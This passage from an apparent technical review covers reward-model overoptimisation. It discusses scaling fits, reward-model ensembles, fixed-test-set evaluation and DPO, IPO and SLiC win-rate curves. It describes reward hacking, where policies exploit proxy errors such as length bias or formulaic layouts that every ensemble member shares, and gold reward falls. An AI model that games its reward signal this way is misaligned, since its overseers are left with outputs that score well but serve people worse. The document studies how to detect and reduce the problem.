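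They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. To test each proxy, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and ran best-of-n for values of n up to 8,192, where the KL is about 8 nats. They recorded the highest average gold reward that the proxy reached at any n, relative to n = 1.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where K is the KL budget, the largest KL divergence from the reference policy that the developer allows. The budget limits the gain until K exceeds log M, after which the data limits it. A later section covers the limit set by K, alongside the mathematical accounts of the rise and fall. The limit set by M has a short proof.

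Suppose there are many possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Each response suits a new prompt with probability p. The developer chooses which pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The reference policy ignores rewards, so it earns the average reward. Another policy's gain is the reward it earns above that average.

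M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. They reveal nothing about the others, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. Now imagine a policy that knows the exact gold reward of every compared response. It would pick the best one that suits the prompt, or an uncompared response if all the suitable ones were below average. No policy could do better with the same data. Call its gain Z. For any positive number t,

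e^(tZ) ≤ 1 + sum of e^(t × (reward − average)) over the compared, suitable responses

because Z is either zero or one of the differences in the sum. With normal rewards each term averages e^(t²s²/2), and on average at most 2pM responses are both compared and suitable. Hence

average of e^(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM · e^(t²s²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²s²/2)

By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials. The same limit therefore holds for e raised to t times the average of Z. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

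average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + ts²/2

This is true for every t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log(1 + 2pM))/s, where it becomes

gain ≤ s · √( 2 log(1 + 2pM) )

For example, with p = 0.01 and 30,000 comparisons, the ceiling is 3.6 standard deviations of gold reward. Ten times as many comparisons raise it only to 4.2. In this model, extra data helps only by improving the best of many random draws, which rises very slowly as the number of draws increases.

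A second proof shows that a gain of this order is achievable. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses uses all M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. The policy can then choose among about p√(2M) suitable responses instead of 2pM. Because √M is inside a logarithm, this only halves the leading term, so for large M the guaranteed gain is smaller than the ceiling by a factor of about √2. Noisy labels lower the guaranteed gain but don't change the ceiling, because its proof assumes perfect knowledge.

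### Whether the data fit √log M

For the 0.6B proxy with clean labels, Aouad and colleagues fitted four formulas to the peak gold reward of ten models. Each formula had the form a + b·f(M), where a and b were free coefficients.

| f(M) | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

These fits rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They are also hard to reconcile with a learning threshold like the one near 2,000 comparisons in the 2022 experiments.

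The paired test finds no significant difference between √log M and log M for this proxy (adjusted p-value 1.00). With noisy labels, log M has a slightly higher R² (0.954 against 0.951 under best-of-n), but the difference is again not significant. The tests favour √log M for the 1.7B and 4B proxies with clean labels, but by small margins, such as 0.970 against 0.963 for one of the 4B fits.

The range of M is the main reason √log M and log M give similar fits. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6. If √log M is plotted against log M over that range, a straight line through the end points is off by at most about 4% of the total rise. The choice of formula matters more for extrapolation. If gold reward rose by one unit across the experiment, a thousandfold increase in data beyond 300,000 comparisons would add about 0.85 units under √log M and 1.11 under log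 M.

The fitted formula also includes a free constant a, which the theorem does not have, so the fit tests how the gain grows but not its predicted size.

### What grew along with M

Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each. The smallest data set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The proxies made one pass over the data, with 600 comparisons in each update, so the smallest set allowed one update and the largest 500. The number of comparisons, the variety of prompts and the amount of training all rose together, and any of them could have produced the trend. The log M formula would fit equally well with the number of prompts in place of M, because the two logarithms differ by a constant that the parameter a absorbs. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a developer should collect more comparisons on existing prompts or write new ones.

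The theory doesn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't explain generalisation. All the test prompts were new, so none of the test responses had appeared in a comparison. Taken literally, the model would then allow no gain. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a stylised measure of how well preference data carries over from one prompt to another, but they do not estimate it. They also checked on four test prompts whether rewards were normally distributed, as the theory assumes, and found longer tails of bad answers than of good ones.

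Their second optimisation method, exponential tilting, is not fully independent of best-of-n, because it reuses the same responses and proxy scores. It weights each of the 8,192 responses to a prompt in proportion to exp(proxy reward/λ), following the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, and averages gold reward with those weights. Aouad and colleagues call this an idealised form of reinforcement learning, though it trains no policy. As λ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the response with the highest proxy reward, which is the one that best-of-n picks at n = 8,192. The similar R² values for the 0.6B proxy, 0.991 under tilting and 0.992 under best-of-n, are therefore unsurprising.

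Tilting also cannot reach a KL divergence above log 8,192, or about 9 nats, whereas PPO can go much higher and produce responses that the reference policy would almost never generate. The paper leaves policy training and human preferences to future work.

### A plateau where the 2022 curves fall

The expression √min(log M, K) grows with K until K reaches log M, then stays flat. It never falls, so it cannot describe overoptimisation as the term is used here.

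The flat stretch occurs because the proxy reward in the proof is each response's expected gold reward given the comparisons. Averaged over many prompts, proxy and gold reward are then equal, so a policy that raises one raises the other. A reward model trained on a finite set of comparisons has no such guarantee. It can give high scores to bad responses, and a policy optimised to produce those responses loses gold reward.

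Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget close to log(pM) and warn that a larger one risks overoptimisation. For best-of-n, where KL is about log n − 1, this would mean increasing n in proportion to the number of comparisons. The theorem supports the advice against a smaller budget, which wastes data, but the warning about a larger one has to rest on experiments. The published fits describe the height of the peak, α²/4β in the 2022 notation, but not its position. They leave α and β undetermined, so they only partly fill the gap in the earlier formulas.

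### Noisy labels and conservative ensembles

Real raters disagree, so several studies have added errors to the gold model's labels. Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, which changed 33.6% of them. The √log M formula still fitted, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963. The abstract's range of 97% to 99% covers only the clean labels. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy data needs more comparisons before the trend becomes clear.

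In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested ensembles as a possible remedy. They rebuilt the 2022 set-up from open models, with a 1.4B policy, a 7B gold model and proxies of 7M, 44M and 1.3B parameters. In one version of the data they flipped 25% of the labels, a typical rate of disagreement between people. They reproduced the rise and fall of gold reward, but the fall was hard to observe under best-of-n with clean labels, even at their maximum of n = 12,500.

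The horizontal positions of their PPO curves can't be compared with those of the 2022 curves, because they estimated KL as half the average squared log ratio between the two policies. This estimate is accurate only while the policies are close. If every response had a log ratio of 10, the KL would be 10 nats but the estimate would be 50.

To reduce overoptimisation, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores. They compared three rules for doing this: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and taking the mean minus a multiple of the variance between the scores. The last two are conservative, because a response scores well only if the reward models give it broadly similar, high scores.

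With 44M proxies and best-of-n, the ensembles achieved a final gold reward about 30% higher than the average single reward model on clean labels and 75% higher on noisy ones. Gold reward did not fall anywhere in the range under the conservative rules, but it still fell under the plain mean when the labels were noisy.

PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced the fall in gold score but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without visibly reducing performance, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. The penalty was more useful with an ensemble than it had been in the 2022 runs, where it worked like early stopping.

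The conservative rules seem to work because they steer the policy away from responses that some reward models in the ensemble overrate. With noisy labels, the variance between the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimised their mean, so the policy was moving towards such responses. The variance grew by only about 20% when the rule penalised it. Ensembles also helped with the 1.3B proxies, so they add to the benefit of a larger reward model. Four members did noticeably better than three, and a fifth made little difference.

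### Errors that all the reward models share

An ensemble can only correct errors on which its members differ. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much members differ when reward models are trained on human preferences instead of a gold model's labels. They trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually consistent news summaries. A larger T5 model, trained on the same data, served as the gold standard only for evaluation. Because this model might share the smaller reward models' errors, they also used a separate language model, PaLM 2, as a judge.

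The reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. For Reddit summaries, the 770M models averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But in best-of-n with 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time, on both the Reddit and the assistant task. Each model's top-scoring responses also scored much lower under reward models from other pretraining runs than under those from the same run, and larger models did not close the gap. During reinforcement learning, the reward models' scores for the policy's responses agreed less and less, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

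Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds generalised better than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, and that both outperformed single reward models. The ensemble members in the experiments by Coste and colleagues differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, so they were less varied than they could have been.

Neither kind of ensemble eliminated the problem. Policies wrote summaries that were too short when trained for factual consistency and too long when trained for summary quality, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. All the reward models in the ensemble made the same mistake in each case, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

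This probably explains much of the contrast with the more optimistic results of Coste and colleagues. Randomly flipped labels don't consistently favour long or short answers, so what a reward model learns from them depends partly on its seed. Human preference data can contain a consistent bias that every model trained on it can learn. Gold-model experiments with random noise will therefore tend to overstate how well ensembles work on human data.

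*Helping or Herding?* also describes a methodological problem that affects other studies. Preference data determine only the differences between rewards, so five reward models can have different baselines, which may make the lowest of their scores meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training loss that keeps the baselines close to zero.

They also trained a separate policy to rough convergence for each strength of the KL penalty, because a policy halfway through a run may not be the best available at its KL distance. The PPO curves in the 2022 study and in the one by Coste and colleagues follow a policy through training, so their shape may partly reflect the path of the run as well as the quality of the proxy.

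Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring layers on one shared model. With a 1.3B proxy and a 6.7B gold model, gold reward again rose and then fell under plain PPO, and training against the shared model reached about the same gold reward as training against three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other variants, including averaging several reward models' weights and using ensembles whose members differ only in small added sets of weights.

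Another possible remedy is to retrain the reward model on new human feedback as the policy changes. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), doing this repeatedly slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would still help when the reward model is retrained this way.

### Predicting overoptimisation from a fixed test set

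Tracing a gold-reward curve takes a lot of compute, so developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on a fixed set of response pairs, such as RewardBench. The 2022 experiments gave only weak evidence that validation loss predicts overoptimisation. Coste and colleagues later found that, among their 44M-parameter proxies, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did.

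Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a proxy's accuracy predicts the result of optimising it. They trained ten 8B reward models, flipping a different share of the training labels for each, and used each in turn as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they measured the proxy's accuracy as how often it agreed with the gold model on RewardBench. They also measured how much gold reward a policy gained from optimising the proxy, as a fraction of what it gained from optimising the gold model directly. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy therefore helps predict the result, but proxies with nearly equal accuracy could lead to quite different gains in gold reward.

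Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would predict in the simplest case, where the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. They solved the resulting equation numerically, but it has an exact solution:

gold reward gained / proxy reward gained = sin²( π × (accuracy − ½) )

With a proxy that is 60% accurate, gold reward would rise by about 10% as much as proxy reward. At 75% accuracy it would rise half as much, and at 90% accuracy about 90% as much. In this model gold reward always rises in proportion to proxy reward, so this kind of noise alone can never make gold reward fall.

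The best-of-n curves showed both behaviours. When the gold model was the one with no flipped labels, gold reward hardly fell for any proxy. When it was the one with 15% flipped labels, gold reward fell noticeably for nearly all of them, although the pairs had similar accuracy. Whether a study sees a fall thus depends on its choice of gold model as well as on its proxies. (The distances on these plots also differ from those in other studies, because Wen and colleagues used logarithms to base 2.)

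The best choice of test pairs also depends on the algorithm. Accuracy best predicted results for best-of-n when the test paired middling responses with poor ones, and for PPO when it paired very good responses with middling ones. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO's stronger optimisation, which moves the policy towards responses near the top of the gold ranking, where the proxy's errors matter most.

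Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied overoptimisation in mathematics, where the correctness of an answer can serve as the gold reward. They used 14 existing reward models that had not learned from a common gold model, which is closer to practice than the 2022 design. For each, they ran best-of-n up to n = 1,024 on 500 problems and fitted the 2022 formula d(α − βd) to both the gold and the proxy reward. Their "degree of overoptimisation" is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the gold curve. This measures the gap between the rewards rather than a fall in gold reward, so the value would also be high if the gold reward rose steadily and the proxy reward rose much faster.

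The measure tracked the results of PPO well, with r² above 0.7. It also tracked best-of-64, though part of that agreement is built in where the problems were the same. But it took more than 500,000 responses per reward model, so Kim and colleagues tried 16 cheaper tests based on fixed responses. These are some of the results for one of their two policies:

| Correct responses | Incorrect responses | r² with the degree of overoptimisation |
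|---|---|---|
| One, by a person | One, by an early version of GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, by a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Three, by randomly chosen models | Three, by randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

RewardBench uses the pairing in the top row for mathematics. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could do well by scoring length or style instead of the reasoning. The figures come from only 14 reward models, and the same 14 were used to compare all the tests. Even so, they suggest that the weak relationship between accuracy and overoptimisation in earlier work was partly due to poor test pairs.

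A test that tracked overoptimisation more closely did not always predict PPO results better. One test had an r² near 0.9 for the degree of overoptimisation but only 0.74 for PPO results, where another test exceeded 0.83. The degree of overoptimisation comes from best-of-n curves, and a test that matches those curves very closely can miss factors that matter for a different algorithm.

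## Direct alignment algorithms measured by a judge model's win rate

DPO, IPO and SLiC have no separate reward model, so Rafailov and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) dropped the proxy curve. They measured only how the gold reward, a win rate judged by GPT-4, changed with distance.

### Sixty-three training runs

The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using about 92,000 pairs of summaries from OpenAI's TL;DR dataset. In each pair, a person had marked the better summary. The models came from Pythia, a family of open language models, and had 1, 2.8 or 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers first gave the models supervised fine-tuning on the same task, then trained each size with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of λ, for a total of 63 runs. Each run made one pass over the data. They evaluated the final models and four evenly spaced intermediate checkpoints saved during training.

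In each evaluation, the model summarised 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 Turbo compared each summary with the dataset's summary of the same post. The two summaries appeared in random order because such judges are known to favour one position. The same posts were also used to estimate KL. Each configuration ran only once, so the results have no error bars.

A small λ gives a run what Rafailov and colleagues call a wide KL budget, through its effect on the gradient of the DPO loss. Each pair's contribution to that gradient is proportional to λσ(−z), where z is λ times the gap between the log ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. At the start z is zero for every pair, so changing λ only rescales the gradient, and RMSProp, the optimiser in these runs, largely cancels that effect. All seven runs should therefore start learning at roughly the same speed.

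They diverge as the gap grows. Suppose the gap for some pair is 30 nats. With λ = 0.1, z is 3 and the pair's pull under DPO has dropped to about a tenth of its initial strength. With λ = 0.01, z is 0.3 and the pull is still at 85%. SLiC stops pushing at z = 1 and IPO pushes back beyond it, so the target gap for both is 10 nats with λ = 0.1 and 100 nats with λ = 0.01. A small λ lets the policy move far from its starting point, but how far it moves also depends on how long it trains.

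### The rise and fall, then and since

Under all three methods, the win rate first rose with d and then fell. Rafailov and colleagues found this shape among the final models, which differ in λ, and again when they added the intermediate checkpoints. Pooling the checkpoints with the final models assumes that a policy's win rate depends on its distance and not on how it was trained to reach that distance. This assumption resembles the 2022 finding that penalised and unpenalised PPO runs overlapped, but the 2024 study does not test it separately.

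Many runs with a wide KL budget reached their best win rate after only 25% of the data. Their win rate then fell for the rest of the pass, while KL rose almost continuously. No pair was repeated during that pass, so repetition cannot explain the decline.

With so few checkpoints, though, the true peak could come well before or after the checkpoint with the highest score. One pass takes about 720 updates, so a quarter of a pass is about 180, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150.

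The same paper includes a smaller check on a different model and kind of data, using Gemma 2 2B trained on Anthropic's collection of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. Plots of win rate against KL showed similar trends for DPO and SLiC. The check left out IPO.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, but the same rise and fall has since appeared in newer ones. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trained Llama-3.2-3B on Reddit summaries for two passes, with three random seeds. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, used the 8B Llama 3 Instruct model on the same task. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the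 data distribution*, used general chatbot prompts instead. They tested mainly three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with some tests at 34 billion, and report a rise and a significant drop for every base model they tried.

| Study | Source of the win rate | When DPO's win rate peaked |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, against dataset summaries | After a quarter of the first pass in many wide-budget runs |
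| Nguyen and colleagues | An 8B gold reward model, against preferred summaries | After 30–40% of the data, at λ = 0.01 |
| Pipano and colleagues | GPT-4, against the starting model | At the first checkpoint, after one pass |
| Barla and colleagues | The AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, against the starting model | Within the first few passes |

The peak therefore does not always come after a quarter of a pass. These studies differ in data, model, λ and learning rate, and any of these could move it.

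The size of the initial rise in win rate also varies. In the experiments by Pipano and colleagues, DPO's win rate against the starting model was 51.8% after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. The first figure has an uncertainty of one point, so DPO barely improved on the starting model before its win rate fell. Unlike the Pythia models, their starting model had already gone through instruction training, so it may have had less to learn from the summaries.

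### IPO and the smallest model

IPO was less prone to overoptimisation than DPO and SLiC, which behaved similarly. At the same λ, IPO generally ended at a lower KL, and with the 6.9B model its win rate declined little or not at all. These results are consistent with Azar and colleagues' argument for IPO's squared loss.

IPO's advantage at equal λ might come entirely from moving a shorter distance, which gives it less opportunity to overoptimise. Showing that it also achieves a higher win rate at a given distance would require comparing methods at equal d, with enough repeated runs to tell a real difference from noise.

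The 1B model reached much higher KL than the others at the same λ, began to overoptimise almost immediately, and had much lower win rates. The 6.9B model was the least prone to overoptimisation. These results are compatible with the 2022 finding that a 1.2B and a 6B policy peaked at almost the same KL, because those two policies shared one proxy. In direct alignment, a smaller network is also a weaker implicit reward model, and smaller reward models had led to earlier peaks in 2022 as well.

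The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that direct alignment algorithms overoptimise, but suggests that they allow fixed KL distances, which would make the trade-off easier to manage. The Pythia runs support this only in part. Within one method and model size, λ clearly influenced the final KL, but the same λ led to different distances under another loss or with another model. KL was also still rising when training ended.

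### The 2022 formula with win rates in place of scores

Rafailov and colleagues fitted their results with the 2022 reinforcement learning formula, d(α − β log d), replacing the gold reward with the win rate. They compared the formula's root-mean-square error, a measure of how far the points typically lie from the curve, with that of two quadratics. The last column below assumes a peak at d = 5, chosen only for illustration.

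| Curve | Error | d at which the curve is back at its starting level |
|---|---|---|
| d(α − β log d) | Lowest, with the next | 13.6 |
| Quadratic in d | About the same | 10 |
| Quadratic in KL | About twice as large | 7.1 |

The quadratic in KL is a weak baseline. It is symmetrical about its peak, so a rise over the first 25 nats implies an equal fall over the next 25. The 2022 formula would spread the same fall over about 160 nats. If win rates decline slowly after the peak, a quadratic in KL will fit badly.

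Rafailov and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that the reinforcement learning formula described direct alignment accurately, but they also report that a quadratic in d fit about as well. Without a constant term, the quadratic is the 2022 formula for best-of-n, so their fits give no reason to group direct alignment with PPO rather than with best-of-n. The next section covers the statistical question of whether such data could ever distinguish the two formulas.

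The paper plots the fitted curves but has no table of α and β. Rafailov and colleagues describe both as constants that depend on the number of parameters and the amount of reward-model data, as in the 2022 work, without giving a trend for their own models. The larger Pythia models clearly overoptimised less, but readers can't check from the published numbers whether β fell with the logarithm of model size, as it did for the proxy reward models in 2022.

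The formula was designed for recentred scores and is also poorly suited to win rates. It gives zero at d = 0, but a model identical to the reference policy still wins some of its comparisons with the dataset's summaries. For example, a curve that peaks at a win rate of 60% at d = 5 must have β = 0.12 and α = 0.31, which gives a win rate of 6% at d = 0.1. A policy that has moved so little would presumably win about as often as the reference policy, whose win rate is unlikely to be that low. Subtracting the reference policy's win rate before fitting would solve the problem, but the paper does not mention this step.

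Win rates also compress differences in reward near the top of the scale. Under Bradley–Terry, one extra unit of reward raises a win rate of 50% to 73%, but a win rate of 95% only to 98%. A formula that fits gold scores exactly therefore cannot fit win rates exactly, although both may peak in much the same place.

### How much of the decline is length

Longer answers are an obvious suspect. Earlier in 2024, Park and colleagues had shown that models trained with DPO write longer and longer responses, while their win rate stops improving after a certain point. They proposed a correction, which follows from the same algebra as DPO itself. Subtract a price c for every token from the reward in the penalised objective, solve for the reward as before, and the loss becomes

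loss = − average of log σ( z + c · (length of y⁺ − length of y⁻) )

If the preferred summary is longer, the new term already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy has less to learn from that pair. With c = 0.01 and a preferred summary 100 tokens longer than the other, the term alone gives the preferred summary a 73% probability of being chosen, before training has changed the policy.

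Rafailov and colleagues applied the length correction to the 2.8B model, but it still overoptimised. Its win rates were higher than the standard model's after adjusting for length, but it did worse where the KL constraint was weak. They suggest that the correction might aggravate overoptimisation. A year later, in Nguyen and colleagues' summarisation runs, length-corrected DPO declined like plain DPO at λ = 0.01, so length is at most one of the features that these policies exploit.

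The researchers then measured how closely the implicit reward follows length. They sampled summaries of held-out posts from each model and regressed the log ratio log( π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ) on the number of tokens. Length explained much more of the variation in log ratios (a higher R²) for the 1B model than for the two larger ones, and more for runs with a small KL budget than for runs with a large one. The researchers hypothesise that a policy with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on simple features such as length.

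If greater distance goes with a lower R², the 1B model should have had a lower R² than the others, because it moved further at a given λ. Its R² was higher, so the effect of size is not just a by-product of distance. Reliance on length was strongest at small budgets, while win rates fell at large ones, which again suggests that something else caused the decline.

Part of the correlation, however, would exist even if the policy had no preference for length. A response's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios, and in responses the policy itself wrote, each token adds a positive amount on average, so longer summaries would tend to have larger log ratios. The differences in R² between models are therefore better evidence than the level of R².

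### Training metrics miss the peak

A developer who trains with DPO can measure the loss on held-out pairs and the accuracy of the implicit reward (the share of pairs in which it ranks the preferred response higher) with little extra computation. If either tracked the win rate, the developer wouldn't need to sample summaries and pay for a judge model to evaluate them.

Neither accuracy nor loss predicted win rate well in these experiments. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both fitted the preferences better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, the correlation disappeared. Loss was no more informative than accuracy. Rafailov and colleagues contrast this with ordinary pretraining, where a lower loss reliably goes with a better model. In experiments by Wen and colleagues,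 the accuracy of separate reward models was a somewhat better predictor. Noise in the win rates will have hidden some of the correlation in the Pythia runs, but it probably didn't hide a strong one.

Accuracy fails partly because it depends only on which response has the larger log ratio. If every gap in log ratios doubled, accuracy would stay the same, while KL would roughly quadruple as long as the changes were small. A policy can therefore move a long way, past the peak if there is one, without any change in accuracy.

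The loss is similarly uninformative when λ changes, because it depends on λ times the gap, so halving λ and doubling the gap leaves it the same. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) reports training Qwen3-4B with λ at 0.02 and at 0.01, with the learning rate doubled in the second case. From the end of the first pass onwards, the two validation losses differed by at most 0.005 nats, averaged over four seeds. The KL per token was between 2.9 and 4.1 times as large with the smaller λ, which makes d about 1.7 to 2 times as large. Two runs with nearly the same loss can therefore be at quite different points on an overoptimisation curve.

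Early stopping on validation loss also works poorly, as Barla and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the lowest loss did not have the best win rate. Their remedy adapts the conservative ensembles from the work on reward models. They train several policies with a DPO-style loss on separate parts of the data and favour responses that all of them give a reasonably high probability. With enough members, the win rate rose and then levelled off. Too many members lowered it for two of the models, because each member had less data to learn from.

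### The falling probability of preferred responses

During DPO training, the probability of the preferred responses often falls along with that of the rejected ones. This looks like a fault, since the method is meant to favour the preferred response, but Rafailov and colleagues argue that some fall is to be expected. If supervised fine-tuning has taught the reference policy to imitate the preferred responses, averaging over them is roughly the same as averaging over the reference policy's own output:

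average of log( π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) ) ≈ average, over y drawn from π₀, of log( π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ) = −KL(π₀‖π)

The right-hand side is the negative forward KL, which takes the two policies in the opposite order from the KL used elsewhere. KL is never negative, so the average on the left is at most zero, and it falls as the two policies move further apart.

Rafailov and colleagues plotted the win rates again, with the square root of this quantity on the horizontal axis. The new plot closely resembled the original, with a rise, a peak and a decline. Quality therefore improved while the preferred summaries were losing probability. They conclude that this loss is not necessarily harmful and is even needed for improvement. The plot does not establish that the loss is needed, because it shows the two happening together in standard training but does not include a run that prevented the loss.

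Pipano and colleagues came close to such a run two years later. Their loss, SquaredPO, divides λ by the ratio of a response's current probability to its original one, so it resists further decreases more strongly as the probability falls. The preferred summaries lost much less probability than under DPO. Of those that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing it in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. SquaredPO's win rate stayed just above 50%, at 50.8%, 50.6% and 51.0% after one, two and four passes. Limiting the loss of probability prevented the damage in this experiment, but DPO gained so little on the same task that it is unclear whether the limit also reduces improvement.

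When the preferred and rejected responses lose probability, other responses must gain it. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline in quality to this shift. They support the explanation with a small artificial decision problem and a proof that many policies minimise the same loss, both covered in a later section.

### People supplied the labels and GPT-4 the verdicts

The 2022 and 2024 studies differ most in where their preferences come from. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, one gold model labelled the training pairs and scored the optimised policies, so a perfect proxy would have agreed with the gold reward everywhere. In the Pythia experiments, people labelled the pairs and GPT-4 judged the results. Even if unlimited data and a perfect fit produced the best policy by the labellers' standard, GPT-4 could still rate it lower wherever its judgements differ from theirs. A falling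 win rate may therefore reflect both errors in what the policy learned from the labels and disagreement between the labellers and the judge.

Nguyen and colleagues removed the mismatch between labellers and judge. They trained an 8B reward model on human preferences, and it predicted the preferred response in 75.2% of held-out pairs. They then used this model both to relabel the Reddit pairs and to decide the win rates, as in the 2022 study. DPO's win rate still rose and then fell at λ = 0.01, so overoptimisation in direct alignment can occur without the mismatch. It is unknown how much of the decline in the Pythia runs the mismatch explains.

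They also drew the 2022 reinforcement learning curve through their win rates, plotted against d, but didn't compare it with other formulas. The horizontal positions of their points are open to question because the formula for estimating KL in their appendix inverts a probability ratio. Taken literally, it would inflate large distances enormously, so it is probably a misprint.

Their method weights each training pair by how probable its two responses are under the current policy, up to a cap, so pairs gradually stop influencing the policy as it moves away from them. At λ = 0.01, this version of DPO settled at a d of about 5.5 and its win rate did not decline. Of the other remedies they tried at that setting, only χPO, which penalises large probability ratios more strongly, also prevented the decline.

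Another of their experiments shows how much the choice of judge can matter. They trained several methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and measured win rates twice, once with a reward model and once with a GPT-4 model:

| Method | Win rate by the reward model | Win rate by the GPT-4 model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| DPO with the length correction | 83.9% | 58.0% |
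| DPO with their weighting | 84.6% | 74.0% |

DPO with the length correction scored two points higher than plain DPO under one judge and thirteen points lower under the other. The choice of judge could therefore change whether a curve rises or falls, so the peak in the Pythia experiments may depend on using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

Rafailov and colleagues ran neither PPO nor best-of-n on the Pythia models. Comparing their peaks with those of 2022 therefore means comparing two studies that differ in task, model family, source of labels and unit of gold reward as well as in algorithm. Their results show that direct alignment also produces a rise and a fall, and that a 2022 formula can describe it, but not whether DPO peaks sooner or later than PPO would have with the same summaries.

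## What the fitted curves can and cannot distinguish

The 2022 reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates of direct alignment algorithms, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well. The two formulas have similar shapes over the distances where most studies have data, which helps explain the similar fits.

### The two formulas on a common scale

Each formula has two coefficients. Both disappear if we divide gold reward by its peak value and replace the distance d with u, the ratio of d to its value at that peak.

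For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. Putting d = uα/2β into d(α − βd) and dividing by the height leaves

u(2 − u)

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance. Since log d = log u + α/β − 1, the bracket α − β log d equals β(1 − log u), which leaves

u(1 − log u)

So α and β only stretch the curves. All best-of-n curves have the same shape, and all reinforcement learning curves share a different one. The last column below gives the same calculation for the quadratic in KL, the weak baseline in the 2024 study.

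| u | Best-of-n, u(2 − u) | Reinforcement learning, u(1 − log u) | Quadratic in KL, u²(2 − u²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | −0.56 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.61 | −8 |

The two 2022 formulas are much closer to each other than to the quadratic in KL. If the gold reward is a win rate that rises by 15 percentage points from the start to the peak, the two formulas differ by 1.5 points at u = 0.5, 2.1 at u = 1.5 and 9.2 at u = 2. With 256 prompts, as in the Pythia experiments, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5/256), or 3.1 points. Only the gap at u = 2 is clearly larger than this standard error.

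### Two curves that agree where the data are

The table still makes the formulas look easier to separate than they are, because it lines up their peaks. Someone fitting real data doesn't know where the peak is, and the fit can move it to absorb part of the difference. Take d(1 − 0.5 log d) and d(1 − 0.1733d):

| d | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d(1 − 0.5 log d) | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.35 | 1.23 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
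| d(1 − 0.1733d) | 0.83 | 1.31 | 1.44 | 1.23 | 0.67 | −0.24 |

The curves agree at d = 2 and d = 4, and they peak at d = 2.7 and d = 2.9. If one unit of reward corresponded to 10 points of win rate, the curves would differ by 0.9 points at d = 3 and by 3.1 points at d = 5. A measurement at d = 5 with 256 prompts would therefore separate them by only one standard error, and separating them by two would take about 1,000 prompts.

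The gold reward divided by d, R/d, is a straight line in d under the best-of-n formula and a straight line in log d under the reinforcement learning formula. Over a short range of d, log d is nearly a straight line in d, so the two formulas are hard to distinguish with data from that range.

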